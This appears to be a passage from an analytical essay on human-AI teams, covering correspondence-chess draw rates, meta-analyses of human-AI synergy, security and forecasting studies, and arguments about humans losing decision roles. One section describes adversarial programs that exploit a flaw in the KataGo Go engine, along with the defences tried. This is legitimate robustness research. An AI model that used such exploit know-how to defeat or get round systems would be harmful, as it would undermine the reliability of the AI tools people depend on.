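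In December 2018, avturchin (2018) posted a comment by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, to the forum LessWrong in *Gwern about centaurs*. The headline was that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because humans would soon be "only a liability". Gwern argued that centaurs had never been a stable arrangement because engines were bound to keep improving. He put the centaur era in chess at barely a decade, and thought it would have been shorter if researchers had taken computer chess more seriously after Deep Blue or if the tournaments hadn't stopped. He also blamed Cowen and Kasparov for encouraging complacency about technological unemployment.

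The decade fits the record reasonably well. ZackS won in 2005, centaurs were probably still ahead in 2014, and by 2017 there was no measurable difference. Engines also kept improving. But Gwern cited no results showing that a person made an engine worse, and the 2017 games don't show it either. His claim that the human becomes a liability is a prediction based on the growing gap in strength. The arithmetic of overriding supports it for people who override often, but it doesn't apply to someone who almost always plays the engine's move.

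One commenter objected that chess has a fixed set of options and no hidden information, so it is hard to generalise from it to all human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have generalised from it either, back when they liked the conclusion. That seems to me a fair criticism of Cowen. His 2013 case rested on winning teams whose engines nobody had tested alone, and his 2024 post gives a reason to expect the human to be useless but doesn't test that either.

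The claim about today's engines therefore rests mostly on extrapolation. Infinity Chess can't supply newer results, since its administrator's forum signature lists the site as suspended. If nine games in ten are draws, a direct test would need about 1,000 games between a centaur and its own engine to distinguish a true score of 0.51 from an even one. At the 2014 time limit, a 60-move game can last three and a half hours, so the test could take up to 3,500 hours. Starting from lopsided openings, as Pohl does when he tests engines, would produce more decisive games and make a small difference easier to detect.

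## Correspondence chess when every player has an engine

The Infinity Chess events have stopped, but centaurs still compete in tournaments run by the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF). Players there have days to test an idea that a freestyle team had to judge in minutes, so if people can still improve on engines anywhere in chess, they should be able to do it here. But nearly every game between the best players now ends in a draw, and the players disagree about what that means.

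### Rules and working methods

In the ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, which started in June 2015, each player had 50 days for every ten moves, and time beyond 20 days on a single move counted double. The last games finished in September 2018. An ICCF event that started in June 2024 had a limit of 700 days. Each player began with 50 days and received five more for each of the first 50 moves. Players may claim the result given by endgame tables, which covered up to six pieces in the 2015 final and up to seven in the newer event.

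Jon Edwards, an American chess writer, won the 32nd world correspondence championship in October 2022. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, describes his method. Because he plays 16 games at once and can't risk depending on one machine, he uses two servers that together examine nearly 100 million positions a second. Before play starts, he has a month to go through all his opponents' earlier games and look for openings they have handled badly. During a game, he studies grandmaster games with the same pawn structure, forms a plan, and checks it with the engines. If an engine gives a low evaluation to a line he likes, he plays the line forward several moves and restarts the search from there.

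The work takes a lot of time. *A 30 month tournament* (Fischer, 2016) reports that Leonardo Ljubicic, a Croatian engineer who won the 28th championship, analysed for two to three hours a day and twice as long at weekends.

### Nickel's match with Hydra

An engine once played correspondence chess without human help. In September 2004, Arno Nickel began a correspondence match against Hydra, which decisively beat Michael Adams the following year. Each side had 20 days per game plus two days for every move. Nickel could consult ordinary engines, while Hydra ran on special hardware that calculated about 40 million moves a second.

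Nickel played White in one of the first two games. According to Nickel's notes, Hydra should have attacked his centre at move 23, but it pushed a pawn on the other side of the board. Six moves later Nickel had a knight in the centre that Hydra couldn't drive away. Hydra's next moves looked logical but had no real aim, and it resigned in March 2005.

In his game with Black, Nickel reached a level endgame, and Hydra offered a draw at move 39. Nickel wrote in his notes that he refused because spectators of an exhibition match would want to see how the two sides solved the remaining problems. Hydra made its task harder with a pawn move, then moved its king to the wrong square at move 42, when another king move would still have drawn. It lost on time in a hopeless position.

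Nickel told Lutzenberger that more speed would not have kept Hydra from losing. Even with far more time than in a tournament game, it didn't play better in most of the critical positions, because deep calculation doesn't correct a wrong idea in a quiet position. The players had planned two more games, and the Chessgames page *Arno Nickel* gives the final score as 2½–½, which implies one further draw.

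If two equal players draw half their games, each has about a one-in-nine chance of scoring at least 2½ out of 3 against the other. The match is therefore only mild evidence that Nickel's team was better, although the engine's mistakes are clearer from his notes than from the score. Nobody tested how his own engines would have done against Hydra without him.

### Draws in the world championship finals

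Before players had strong engines, the best won most of their games. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, which ran from 1965 to 1968, with 12 more wins than losses. Marjan Šemrl won six games and drew ten in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. The next table covers four later finals. Each of the first three had 17 players, who met each other once, making 136 games per final.

| Final | Started | Champion's wins | Games with a winner | Share of draws |
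|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28th | June 2013 | 4 | about 13% | about 87% |
| 29th | June 2015 | 3 | 13 of 136 | 90.4% |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2 | 17 of 136 | 87.5% |
| 34th | December 2024 | undecided | none so far | 100% so far |

The figure for the 28th final comes from Fischer, who wrote while a few games were still in progress. The 34th final is still in progress. In August 2026, Tani wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of its games had ended, "unfortunately all in draws!"

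The 32nd final seems to interrupt the trend mainly because one player, Steffen Bock of Germany, lost 13 of its 17 decisive games. The other 16 players drew 116 of the 120 games among themselves, or 96.7%. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a poster ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish, found that the final positions were even, and guessed that Bock had special circumstances. The 33rd final also had at least one decisive game, a 47-move win by Aleksandr Dronov over Olaf Hesse recorded by the ICCF.

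Edwards and three others scored 9 out of 16, each having beaten Bock and one other opponent. The tie-break adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those he drew with. Edwards's other win was against Miroslav Michalek, who finished on 8 points, while his rivals' other wins were against players who finished on 7½, so he won the title by 68.25 to 68.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) admits that one of his two wins "came as the result of a clerical error." Without that win, he would have scored 8½ and missed the title.

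### A win the engines did not see

Edwards had won more convincingly on the way to the final. The clearest example is his game against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, rated 2594. After 20 moves each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and six pawns. White's bishop could move only on light squares and Black's only on dark squares. In such positions an extra pawn is often not enough to win, because the defender can put his king and pawns on squares that the other side's bishop can't attack.

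A 2014 book on this opening considered only castling for White here. Castling wins a pawn, so the engines of the time favoured it. But Black can then blockade the dark squares, and the game is a draw.

Edwards played 21.Rb5, offering to exchange a pair of rooks. After Black accepted and the players traded a few pawns, material was level, and White appeared worse off than if he had castled. But each side still had a rook, and a rook attacks squares of both colours, which makes a blockade much harder to hold. Edwards moved his king to the left side of the board, then brought it back behind Black's pawns and started to capture them. He didn't get ahead in material until move 66, 45 moves after the rook move. An engine looking 40 half-moves ahead would have stopped 50 half-moves short. Black resigned at move 77.

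Edwards had prepared the move before the game began, so this is an example of good preparation, like ZackS's 2005 win with a prepared line. In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards again used a prepared move that engines had rejected. It seemed to lose a knight, and Edwards says his computer's evaluation reflected this for days. Four moves later White could sacrifice a bishop to win by force, and the engine confirmed this once Edwards had entered the moves up to that point. He had written a book about this type of sacrifice, which probably explains why he looked for it.

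Both games date from before Stockfish adopted a neural network. Edwards writes that the new engines have since changed everything.

### The draw with Osipov

In the 32nd final he tried to repeat this kind of success against Sergey Osipov. He chose an opening that fixed the pawns in place, so he could manoeuvre behind them for a long time. He planned to make Black push a pawn from b6 to b3. He could then bring his king to safety, double his rooks on the other side of the board and break through.

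Edwards searched each position for five days or more, and the engine usually gave a dozen moves the same score. He chose among them according to his plan, and at move 71 Black advanced the pawn to b5. Edwards believed he could also force it to b4, but thought this would take more than 50 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Edwards tried another plan. The game ended in a draw at move 119.

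If Edwards was right, he had built an advantage that his engine couldn't recognise, and the fifty-move rule stopped him from using it. But nobody has shown that the plan would have won. Edwards also credits Osipov himself with the defence, which he calls "amazing", so human decisions may have helped Osipov save the game as well as helping Edwards come close to winning it.

### What the players say they contribute

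Edwards gives three main reasons why a person should still direct the engines. Engines plan badly when the pawns are fixed, especially around the end of the opening. They discard lines that look bad at first and don't return to them unless a person makes them. And when ten moves have the same score, a person who knows the structure can choose the one that fits a plan. He also thinks people should choose the opening with this in mind, since a long forced sequence gives the opponent's engine an easy way to a draw.

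Edwards's own games support part of this. He writes that in three games with Black in the final, his opponents chose such lines and he let the computer find the draw. That suggests an engine can defend well enough without much direction if the opponent makes it easy. But Edwards rejects the idea that anyone could draw with correspondence grandmasters by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges those who believe it to prove it. He also grants that hardware matters, and attributes his win over Lobanov partly to Russian players' difficulty in getting powerful computers, although Osipov, who is also Russian, finished level with him on points in the final.

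Fischer agrees, arguing that the continuing success of certain players shows that they do more than copy engine moves. That is fair evidence of skill or effort, but these players may also have consistently had better computers than their rivals.

Stephen Ham, an American correspondence grandmaster with 240 ICCF games, wrote in the 2021 forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* that human input in top-level games was "99% eliminated", apart from players' preferences in the opening. NNUE is the type of network that Stockfish uses. Ham thought that many of Stockfish's scores were wrong and had seen them reverse after long searches, but he believed the remaining errors were too small to decide games. In his view, top events had been close to 100% draws even before the new networks.

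### Does the person add nothing, or do the draws hide it?

In chess, an advantage that falls short of a win earns no extra points. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, believed that correct play should lead to a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's title matches, because modern players make fewer mistakes. The ICCF results suggest that perfect play leads to a draw, though *The future of chess* (2023) points out that nobody has proved it.

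A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could hide a human contribution. A human-engine team plays against the same engine alone. The advantage that one side builds up over a game follows a bell curve, and a side wins if it gets more than one pawn ahead. The human's help adds an average of 0.2 of a pawn per game to the team's advantage. The model ignores White's small advantage from moving first.

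| Typical size of the engines' errors | Starting position | Draws | Team's score per game | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 pawn | balanced | 67% | 0.548 | 34 |
| 0.3 pawn | balanced | 99.6% | 0.502 | 1 |
| 0.3 pawn | one side starts a pawn ahead, and each side has that advantage once | 50% | 0.624 | 88 |

The person helps equally with weak engines, with strong engines, and with strong engines playing from an unbalanced starting position. That help is worth 34 Elo points with weak engines and almost none with strong ones, until the unbalanced position puts the game close to the border between a draw and a win. So in today's finals, a person who adds nothing would get the same results as a person whose help is hidden by the drawing margin, with both contributing close to zero points. Their results would differ only if the conditions changed.

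Another possibility, which Edwards believes, is that people on both sides contribute a lot and cancel each other out. Osipov's defence would be an example. Every entry includes a person, so if they all helped their engines equally, the field would produce the same draws as if nobody helped.

Results from lower levels count somewhat against the idea that people's work prevents losses. In one ICCF qualifying group with results up to March 2025, six players rated from 1938 to 2410 drew all 15 games among themselves, according to the ICCF table. Under the Elo formula, the highest-rated player would be expected to score 0.94 points per game against the lowest. If the idea were right, the weaker players should have lost sometimes, unless their ratings were badly out of date.

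Ozymandias, who had also analysed the 2017 centaur results, posted in the 2021 thread draw rates from his database of correspondence games. Over three years, the rate was close to 60% with the weakest players excluded, 90% among about 2,500 serious players and over 95% among the best thousand or so. Another poster, Uri Blass, attributed the lower rates to weaker players not using engines or not running them for long. If he is right, most of the difference between players comes from how much computing they do, which an engine could do unattended.

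### How small the effect must be

A long run of draws limits how large the share of games with a winner is likely to be. If that share is r, the chance that n games all end in draws is (1 − r)^n, or roughly e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if all n games are drawn, r is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If the 34th final has the usual 17 players, 54% of its games is about 73, which puts the upper limit on the rate of decisive games at 3/73, or 4%. Even if the better player in each pair won every decisive game, that player would average at most 0.02 points per game above an even score, or 14 Elo points. A run of 73 draws would happen about once in 1,500 tries at the 29th final's rate of decisive games, but about once in 12 at the rate among the 16 other players in the 32nd final, so there is no clear evidence yet of a change since the 32nd.

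The limit may be too low, because won games can take longer than draws. Ljubicic's fourth win in the 28th final came 27 months after the start, and the 34th had been running for only 20 months when Tani wrote.

The limit also applies only to differences between centaurs. To measure what people add, the ICCF would have to let an engine play by itself. Drawing all 16 games in a final would prove little, since the engine's true loss rate could still be as high as 17%. But the 2026 semi-finals had ten sections of 13 players each, so an engine added to every section would play 130 games in one season. If it lost none, its loss rate would be below 2.3%, and losses would lower its score by at most about 0.012 points per game, or 8 Elo points. The test would also need to compare the engine's wins with those of the human entrants, who may be better at beating weaker opponents.

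Entering engines without human partners would show whether people prevent losses. To find out whether human help improves play by too little to change a drawn result, games could start from unbalanced openings. Shorter time limits would also bring back mistakes, but they are a poorer test because people would have less time to find them.

### The ICCF's attempts to reduce draws

Players have proposed many ways to address the high number of draws. In a November 2022 thread, *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, Kaan lists ideas such as penalising a player who repeats the position, removing one of White's pawns, and giving three-quarters of a point for stalemating the opponent. That September, another correspondence server had begun trials in which Black could not castle kingside but won if the game was drawn. Nigel Robson, who took part, found the games demanding and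 thought White was a little easier to play, but he had too few results to judge the balance.

Shuffling the pieces at the start has not stopped most games from being drawn. In an ICCF final that used shuffled positions, 40 games had finished by March 2024. Of these, 33 were draws, six were losses on time by the same player, and only one was won on the board.

At the ICCF's August 2023 congress in Amsterdam, Edwards saw promise in a proposal for a new tie-break. The federation's rules for the event that began in June 2024 limited each player to one draw offer every ten moves, which prevents quick agreements but doesn't make a drawn position winnable.

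Nickel (2025) writes in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many tournaments are now draws. In November 2025, the ICCF hosted a test of a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist. Under this system, a win is worth 5–0, and a draw is worth 3–1 if one side has more material at the end and 2–2 if neither does. Thirteen strong players were to play 78 games, with Rutar's points used to separate players who finished level. Nickel, who organised the test, expected the first results to take months.

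The scoring system would show some small advantages in the score, but extra material isn't always an advantage. One reader objected that players would avoid sacrifices to protect their share of a draw. The system might also give human players a new role. Ordinary engines are designed to win the game, so a player who can steer towards an ending with an extra pawn would gain points that the engine isn't designed to seek, until somebody adapted an engine to the new scoring.

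A second ICCF test event uses prescribed openings, in the style of the Top Chess Engine Championship, where engines start from deliberately unbalanced positions. Ham had predicted in 2021 that this would never be popular, because players would not want to spend a year defending openings they hadn't chosen. But in the thread Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, the entrant Harvey Williamson looked forward to an event where "99% of the games will not be draws." That would be a bad outcome for measuring how much people help, because if White won every game, we would learn as little about the players as from a tournament full of draws. The most useful openings would give White about an even chance of winning. The chess author Larry Kaufman noted in Kaan's thread that Stockfish's scale sets +1.00 at exactly that point.

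Correspondence chess has lost many players, but some still compete. Ozymandias counted fewer than 6,000 active correspondence players in the three years to 2021, down from more than 10,000 in 2017. Tani reports that entries for the world championship preliminaries rose by about 23% in 2026, but the number of players in tournaments for master titles fell by 8% in 2025. The ICCF plans to start the 35th final in 2027, and Tani hopes 17 qualified players will want to take part.

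## Human-AI teams in other contests

No engine plays alone in ICCF tournaments, but researchers in other fields have often tested the person, the AI and the team separately. Most of these experiments have no opponent and no clock.

### Experiments that tested all three

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so they yielded 370 effects. Each effect is the synergy (the team's average score minus that of its better member) divided by the standard deviation of the scores to put different tasks on one scale.

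On average, the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of their two members, human or AI, working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a random result from a team would beat a random result from its better member about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were equal. The teams did beat people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

| Experiments | Average synergy, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
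|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

Whether a human-AI team does better than both its members depends on which member is stronger. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, 4 points worse than the AI alone. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either the people or the AI alone.

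In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. In the hotel review task, people needed only a little of this judgment for overriding the AI to help. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were independent, the two would have disagreed on about 48 reviews in 100, and the AI would have been right on 33 of those. Overriding would then have helped if people were more than 2.2 times as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, far below the 19 times in the earlier chess example.

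Chess up to the 2000s doesn't fit the average. Althöfer improved on programs that were stronger than he was. He had years of practice with chess programs, while many of the people in the pooled experiments were crowdworkers doing an unfamiliar task. The experiments' results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average of −0.54 doesn't rule out that skilled people can improve on a stronger machine. The method is also slightly biased against teams, because it treats whichever member scored higher as the better one, and when the two are close, the higher score is partly luck.

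The 2024 analysis predates current models because its search ended in mid-2023. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an automated update that covered only generative AI and drew almost entirely on new studies. Synergy averaged −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18) over the 171 effects for which they could calculate it. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the update doesn't show that teams have become worse relative to their better member. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so it probably also misses the newest models. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

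In the update, synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the studies may explain this. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which the researchers divided the work in advance, and their average synergy of +0.22 could be due to chance. The nearest equivalent in chess is a person who prepares openings and leaves the later moves to the engine.

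### The flaw in KataGo

The board game Go has produced the clearest case of people beating a superhuman program. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine, learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. Its strength depends on how many positions it examines per move, called visits, and with 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best people.

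Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

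The attacker that beats KataGo is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 games on the KGS Go server it ranked at about a novice's level. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

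Kellin Pelrine, an American co-author of the study, learned the method from the attacker's game records. The Financial Times placed him one level below the top amateur ranking. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, an independently built version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. *Human games*, the project's page of game records, lists wins against KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits, and six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Pelrine played all these games without help from a program.

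By the Elo formula, a score of 14 out of 15 implies that Pelrine was 458 points stronger than the bot, which he wasn't. Ratings rely on results mostly following one order, but here KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo and novices beat the attacker. So a chess engine's 1,000-point lead over the best person predicts results in ordinary play but doesn't prove that the engine has no exploitable fault. Nakamura exploited such a fault to beat Rybka in 2008, although Rybka's lead was much smaller.

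A program, not Pelrine, found KataGo's flaw, using about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had practised with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Other players soon used it to beat several more engines, and some found new ring shapes that worked.

### What the defences achieved

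In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using positions with such rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for a way to beat KataGo and KataGo trained against it. For the second, they built a new Go engine around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the fault came from the type KataGo uses. The table adds a result at deeper search from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

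| Defence | Engine's visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

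The rows involve different attackers, so the table doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024. The defences did make attacks take more computing power, and training against a known attack took little computing power and worked well. But each defended engine still lost often to an attacker trained specifically against it. For the engine that had gone through nine rounds, training that attacker took 26% of the computing power spent on the engine. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the engine's computing power, won 81% of its games when the engine used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096.

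The attackers found a second fault in the December 2023 version. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. An attacker using this fault won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Pelrine learned this attack too and beat KataGo with it after some failed attempts. The latest version tested is from May 2024, so the tests don't show how vulnerable today's KataGo is.

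### A person sitting beside KataGo

Pelrine played against the engine rather than helping it choose better moves, so his wins show neither synergy nor a positive human contribution in the sense used for centaurs. But they suggest that a human partner could help KataGo by watching for the rings and stepping in, since Tseng and colleagues write that people can easily teach novices to defend against them.

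The value of this depends on the opponents. Suppose the person stops every ring attack but loses the team 0.01 point in each other game by interfering needlessly. The May 2024 version lost 56% of its games against the attack, so the person would gain the team 0.56 point in each game where an opponent used it. The person would then help overall if opponents used the attack in more than about one game in 57, and would only do harm if they never used it.

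The person would also have to notice the ring in time. In a sample of games that KataGo lost at 10 million visits, its last chance to save the game came on average about eight moves before the capture. The engine's evaluation wouldn't show the danger, just as a chess engine's score doesn't reveal a fortress. More search doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from lost games, it chose a losing move every time.

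A program that recognised rings could do the same job, so a fair test would compare KataGo alone, KataGo with a ring detector and KataGo with a person. The person's remaining advantage would be recognising an attack that nobody had built a detector for. KataGo's history gives only modest support for this advantage, because its users had three years to notice the rings and apparently didn't.

### A security competition with 24 hours on the clock

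In a capture-the-flag competition, players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden strings of text called flags. Tang, Janis and colleagues (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026) ran a 24-hour competition on a university campus, with 95 participants and 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points in total. Forty-one participants joined a study and worked with a chat assistant that gave them access to several AI models. The researchers also ran 12 unattended agents on the same challenges, pairing each of four agent designs with each of three models from the AI company Anthropic.

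The best agent scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second overall. It used about a fifth of the running time and cost $96. The comparison covers AI-assisted people and unattended AI but not people working without AI, so it can't measure how much AI assistance helps people.

Human involvement appears to have hurt most teams, but the comparison was uneven because the agents chose their own tools and wrote their own prompts, while the people worked through a chat assistant. The 4,900 points were also the best of 12 attempts, and 17 of the 41 people in the study had never entered such a competition.

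Tang and colleagues read the 2,299 chat messages to see what went wrong and concluded that people's unclear prompts and missing context often limited the team more than the model's reasoning did. Teams handed over larger tasks as the competition went on. Players with more expertise gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results, while weaker players tended to repeat a request in the hope of a better answer. As in centaur chess, skill in using the machine seems to separate the competitors, but here expertise in the subject mattered too.

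Some challenges were hard for the agents but manageable for people, and others were the reverse. A team could therefore do better than either alone, and Tang and colleagues propose that an agent do most of the work while a person steers it occasionally, though they did not test such a team. A person has time to try this in a 24-hour event, but in a much shorter one the agents' speed would probably leave fewer chances to step in.

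The organisers of an earlier contest with 403 teams counted each entry as either human or AI, so there is no result for mixed teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that the best AI team finished in the top 5% and that four of seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The AI teams were about as fast as the best human teams. Agents did much worse in another event, where the better of two solved 20 of 62 challenges and ranked 859th. How people compare with AI therefore depends heavily on the contest, even within one field and one year.

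### Forecasting

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) comes closest to a three-way contest, comparing prediction markets that had only human traders, only programs, or both. Traders bought and sold contracts on whether published scientific findings would hold up when others repeated the studies, and the final price served as the forecast.

No type of market was best in every field. In one field, the mixed market had a substantially lower average error than the other two. The human market did best in two other fields, with an average error of 0.378 in one of them (a price of 50 cents on every contract would give 0.5). In another field, the AI market predicted three outcomes correctly and the mixed market predicted two. A difference of one outcome could easily be luck, so the mixed market's win in one field is weak evidence of synergy.

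Time limits matter in forecasting partly because they determine how much human work goes into the "AI alone" entry. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of people and language models, gave people seven days to answer. Teams running the models received the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so they wouldn't have time to steer the forecasts by hand. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses ForecastBench forecasts, along with 1,055 forecasts that 111 people made on 52 geopolitical questions in an earlier competition. It uses a rule to combine human and AI forecasts that were already made, so it tests a way of selecting between them, as Shoresh and Loewenstein did in chess, rather than people working with AI.

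*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports a study of 26 teams of three, each of which made forecasts on ten questions. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 could use one of four language models. Comparing the two groups can show whether AI improved on people working without it (augmentation), but not whether people and AI together did better than either alone (synergy). The study's main conclusion is that the people's abilities predicted how well the mixed teams did and the models' benchmark scores did not. But there were only three or four teams per model, which is too few to show that the choice of model doesn't matter.

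The researcher also sorted the people in mixed teams by how they had used the model. Some adopted its answer with little thought, some used it to check their own guess, and others worked through the question with it step by step. Because people chose these styles themselves, a difference in accuracy between the groups could come from differences between the people who prefer each style. An experiment would have to assign the styles at random to find out which works best.

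## Does competition push people out of the deciding seat

Writers on war, software and AI strategy have used centaur chess to predict who will make decisions when AI systems compete with each other. Some expect competition to keep people in charge, because they believe teams led by a person win. Others expect it to remove people, because in chess the person eventually had nothing to add.

### The argument that human direction wins

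Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines. Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, took the idea from centaur chess to explain a speech by Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted such teams at the centre of the Pentagon's plans. A news report Scharre posted at the same time includes Work's account of the 2005 freestyle tournament, in which two amateurs with three PCs won $20,000 "against a field of supercomputers and grandmasters." The first prize was $10,000. More importantly, Work's account does not mention that nobody tested the amateurs' engines without them.

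Scharre's own reasons don't depend on chess. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) summarises his argument that machines are better at handling large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people are better at unexpected situations and moral judgement. One of his examples is an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Radar and computers find the targets and could fire without help, but military doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. In a 2023 book, quoted in an NDU Press review (2023), Scharre still expected the most effective militaries to be those that best combine human and machine decisions.

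Others rely more heavily on chess. *Strategic Centaurs*, a later Modern War Institute essay arguing that commanders should plan with AI, states that people and machines together play better chess than either could alone. In *The centaur programmer*, Alves and Cipriano (2023) predict that programmers working with AI will outperform AI alone because mixed chess teams did so in 2005. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, use centaur chess as a model for AI agents that would play wargames and advise commanders.

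The argument is that teams beat engines because people and machines have different strengths, and that these differences exist in other contests too, so a competitor who removes the person will lose to one who doesn't.

Most of these authors treat the results of 2005 as if they still held. Black and Darken wrote in 2024 that human-engine teams had played better than either could alone, although the 2017 Infinity Chess event had ended in roughly a tie between centaurs and engines. They also cite weaker players who beat grandmasters with a computer's help, which shows only that computers improved human play. But they do report Kasparov's observation that, as engines improved, people went from supplying the strategy to "quality control", checking that the engine's moves served their plans.

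### The argument that competition removes people

In a prediction posted by avturchin, Gwern Branwen took the opposite view, that the human would become a liability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that 15 to 20 years ago a person checking an AI's chess moves could beat either a person or an AI playing alone, but that machines have since overtaken such teams entirely, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. He expects the same in software engineering, after a period of human-AI teamwork that may be "very brief".

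Neither of them sets out every step. A complete version needs five premises:

1. Teams of people and engines once beat engines playing alone.
2. The person's contribution then fell to about nothing.
3. Other contests will go the same way.
4. Once that happens, a person with the final say makes a team weaker.
5. Competitors get rid of whatever makes them weaker.

Human-engine teams probably did once beat engines, though the evidence from Althöfer's teams is stronger than the evidence from the freestyle tournaments. The hopeful argument depends on this claim, but the pessimistic one mostly doesn't, because competitors would have even less reason to keep people involved if people had never improved on engines.

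The person's contribution, measured in points, has also fallen to about zero. The 2017 event and the nearly unbroken run of draws in correspondence finals are consistent with this. Amodei's claim that machines have overtaken the teams goes further, but no tournament has shown that an engine scores more alone than with a competent person's help.

Draws may also hide a small human contribution in chess, because a slight advantage often isn't enough to win. In many other contests, a slight advantage still brings a gain. For example, a trader who predicts prices slightly better than a rival earns slightly more. So human help too small to win a chess game could still be worth paying for elsewhere, even if it no longer improves results in chess tournaments.

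### Whether other contests will follow

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 essay from the ACS research group, generalises from chess to every field. It divides the arrival of AI in a field into three periods. In the first, people are clearly better than AI. In the second, teams of people and AI do better than either alone. In the third, AI alone does about as well as a team. A commenter on the essay proposed telling the periods apart by asking how best to spend a $1,000 budget on a task.

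| Period | Best use of the budget | Examples in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Human | All on people | Research on AI alignment, high-level decisions in organisations |
| Cyborg | Some on each, even if either became ten times dearer or cheaper | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI | All on AI | Chess, Go, shogi |

According to the essay, some fields might not follow this sequence, either because they never reach the AI period or because they skip the cyborg period. The essay argues that even a short cyborg period can matter a great deal, because human-AI teams then have more power than people had before and will probably make the key decisions about deploying AI. If people wait until AI is clearly stronger, it may be too late to change course. The essay therefore recommends practising teamwork with AI now, especially in the fields where automation is furthest along.

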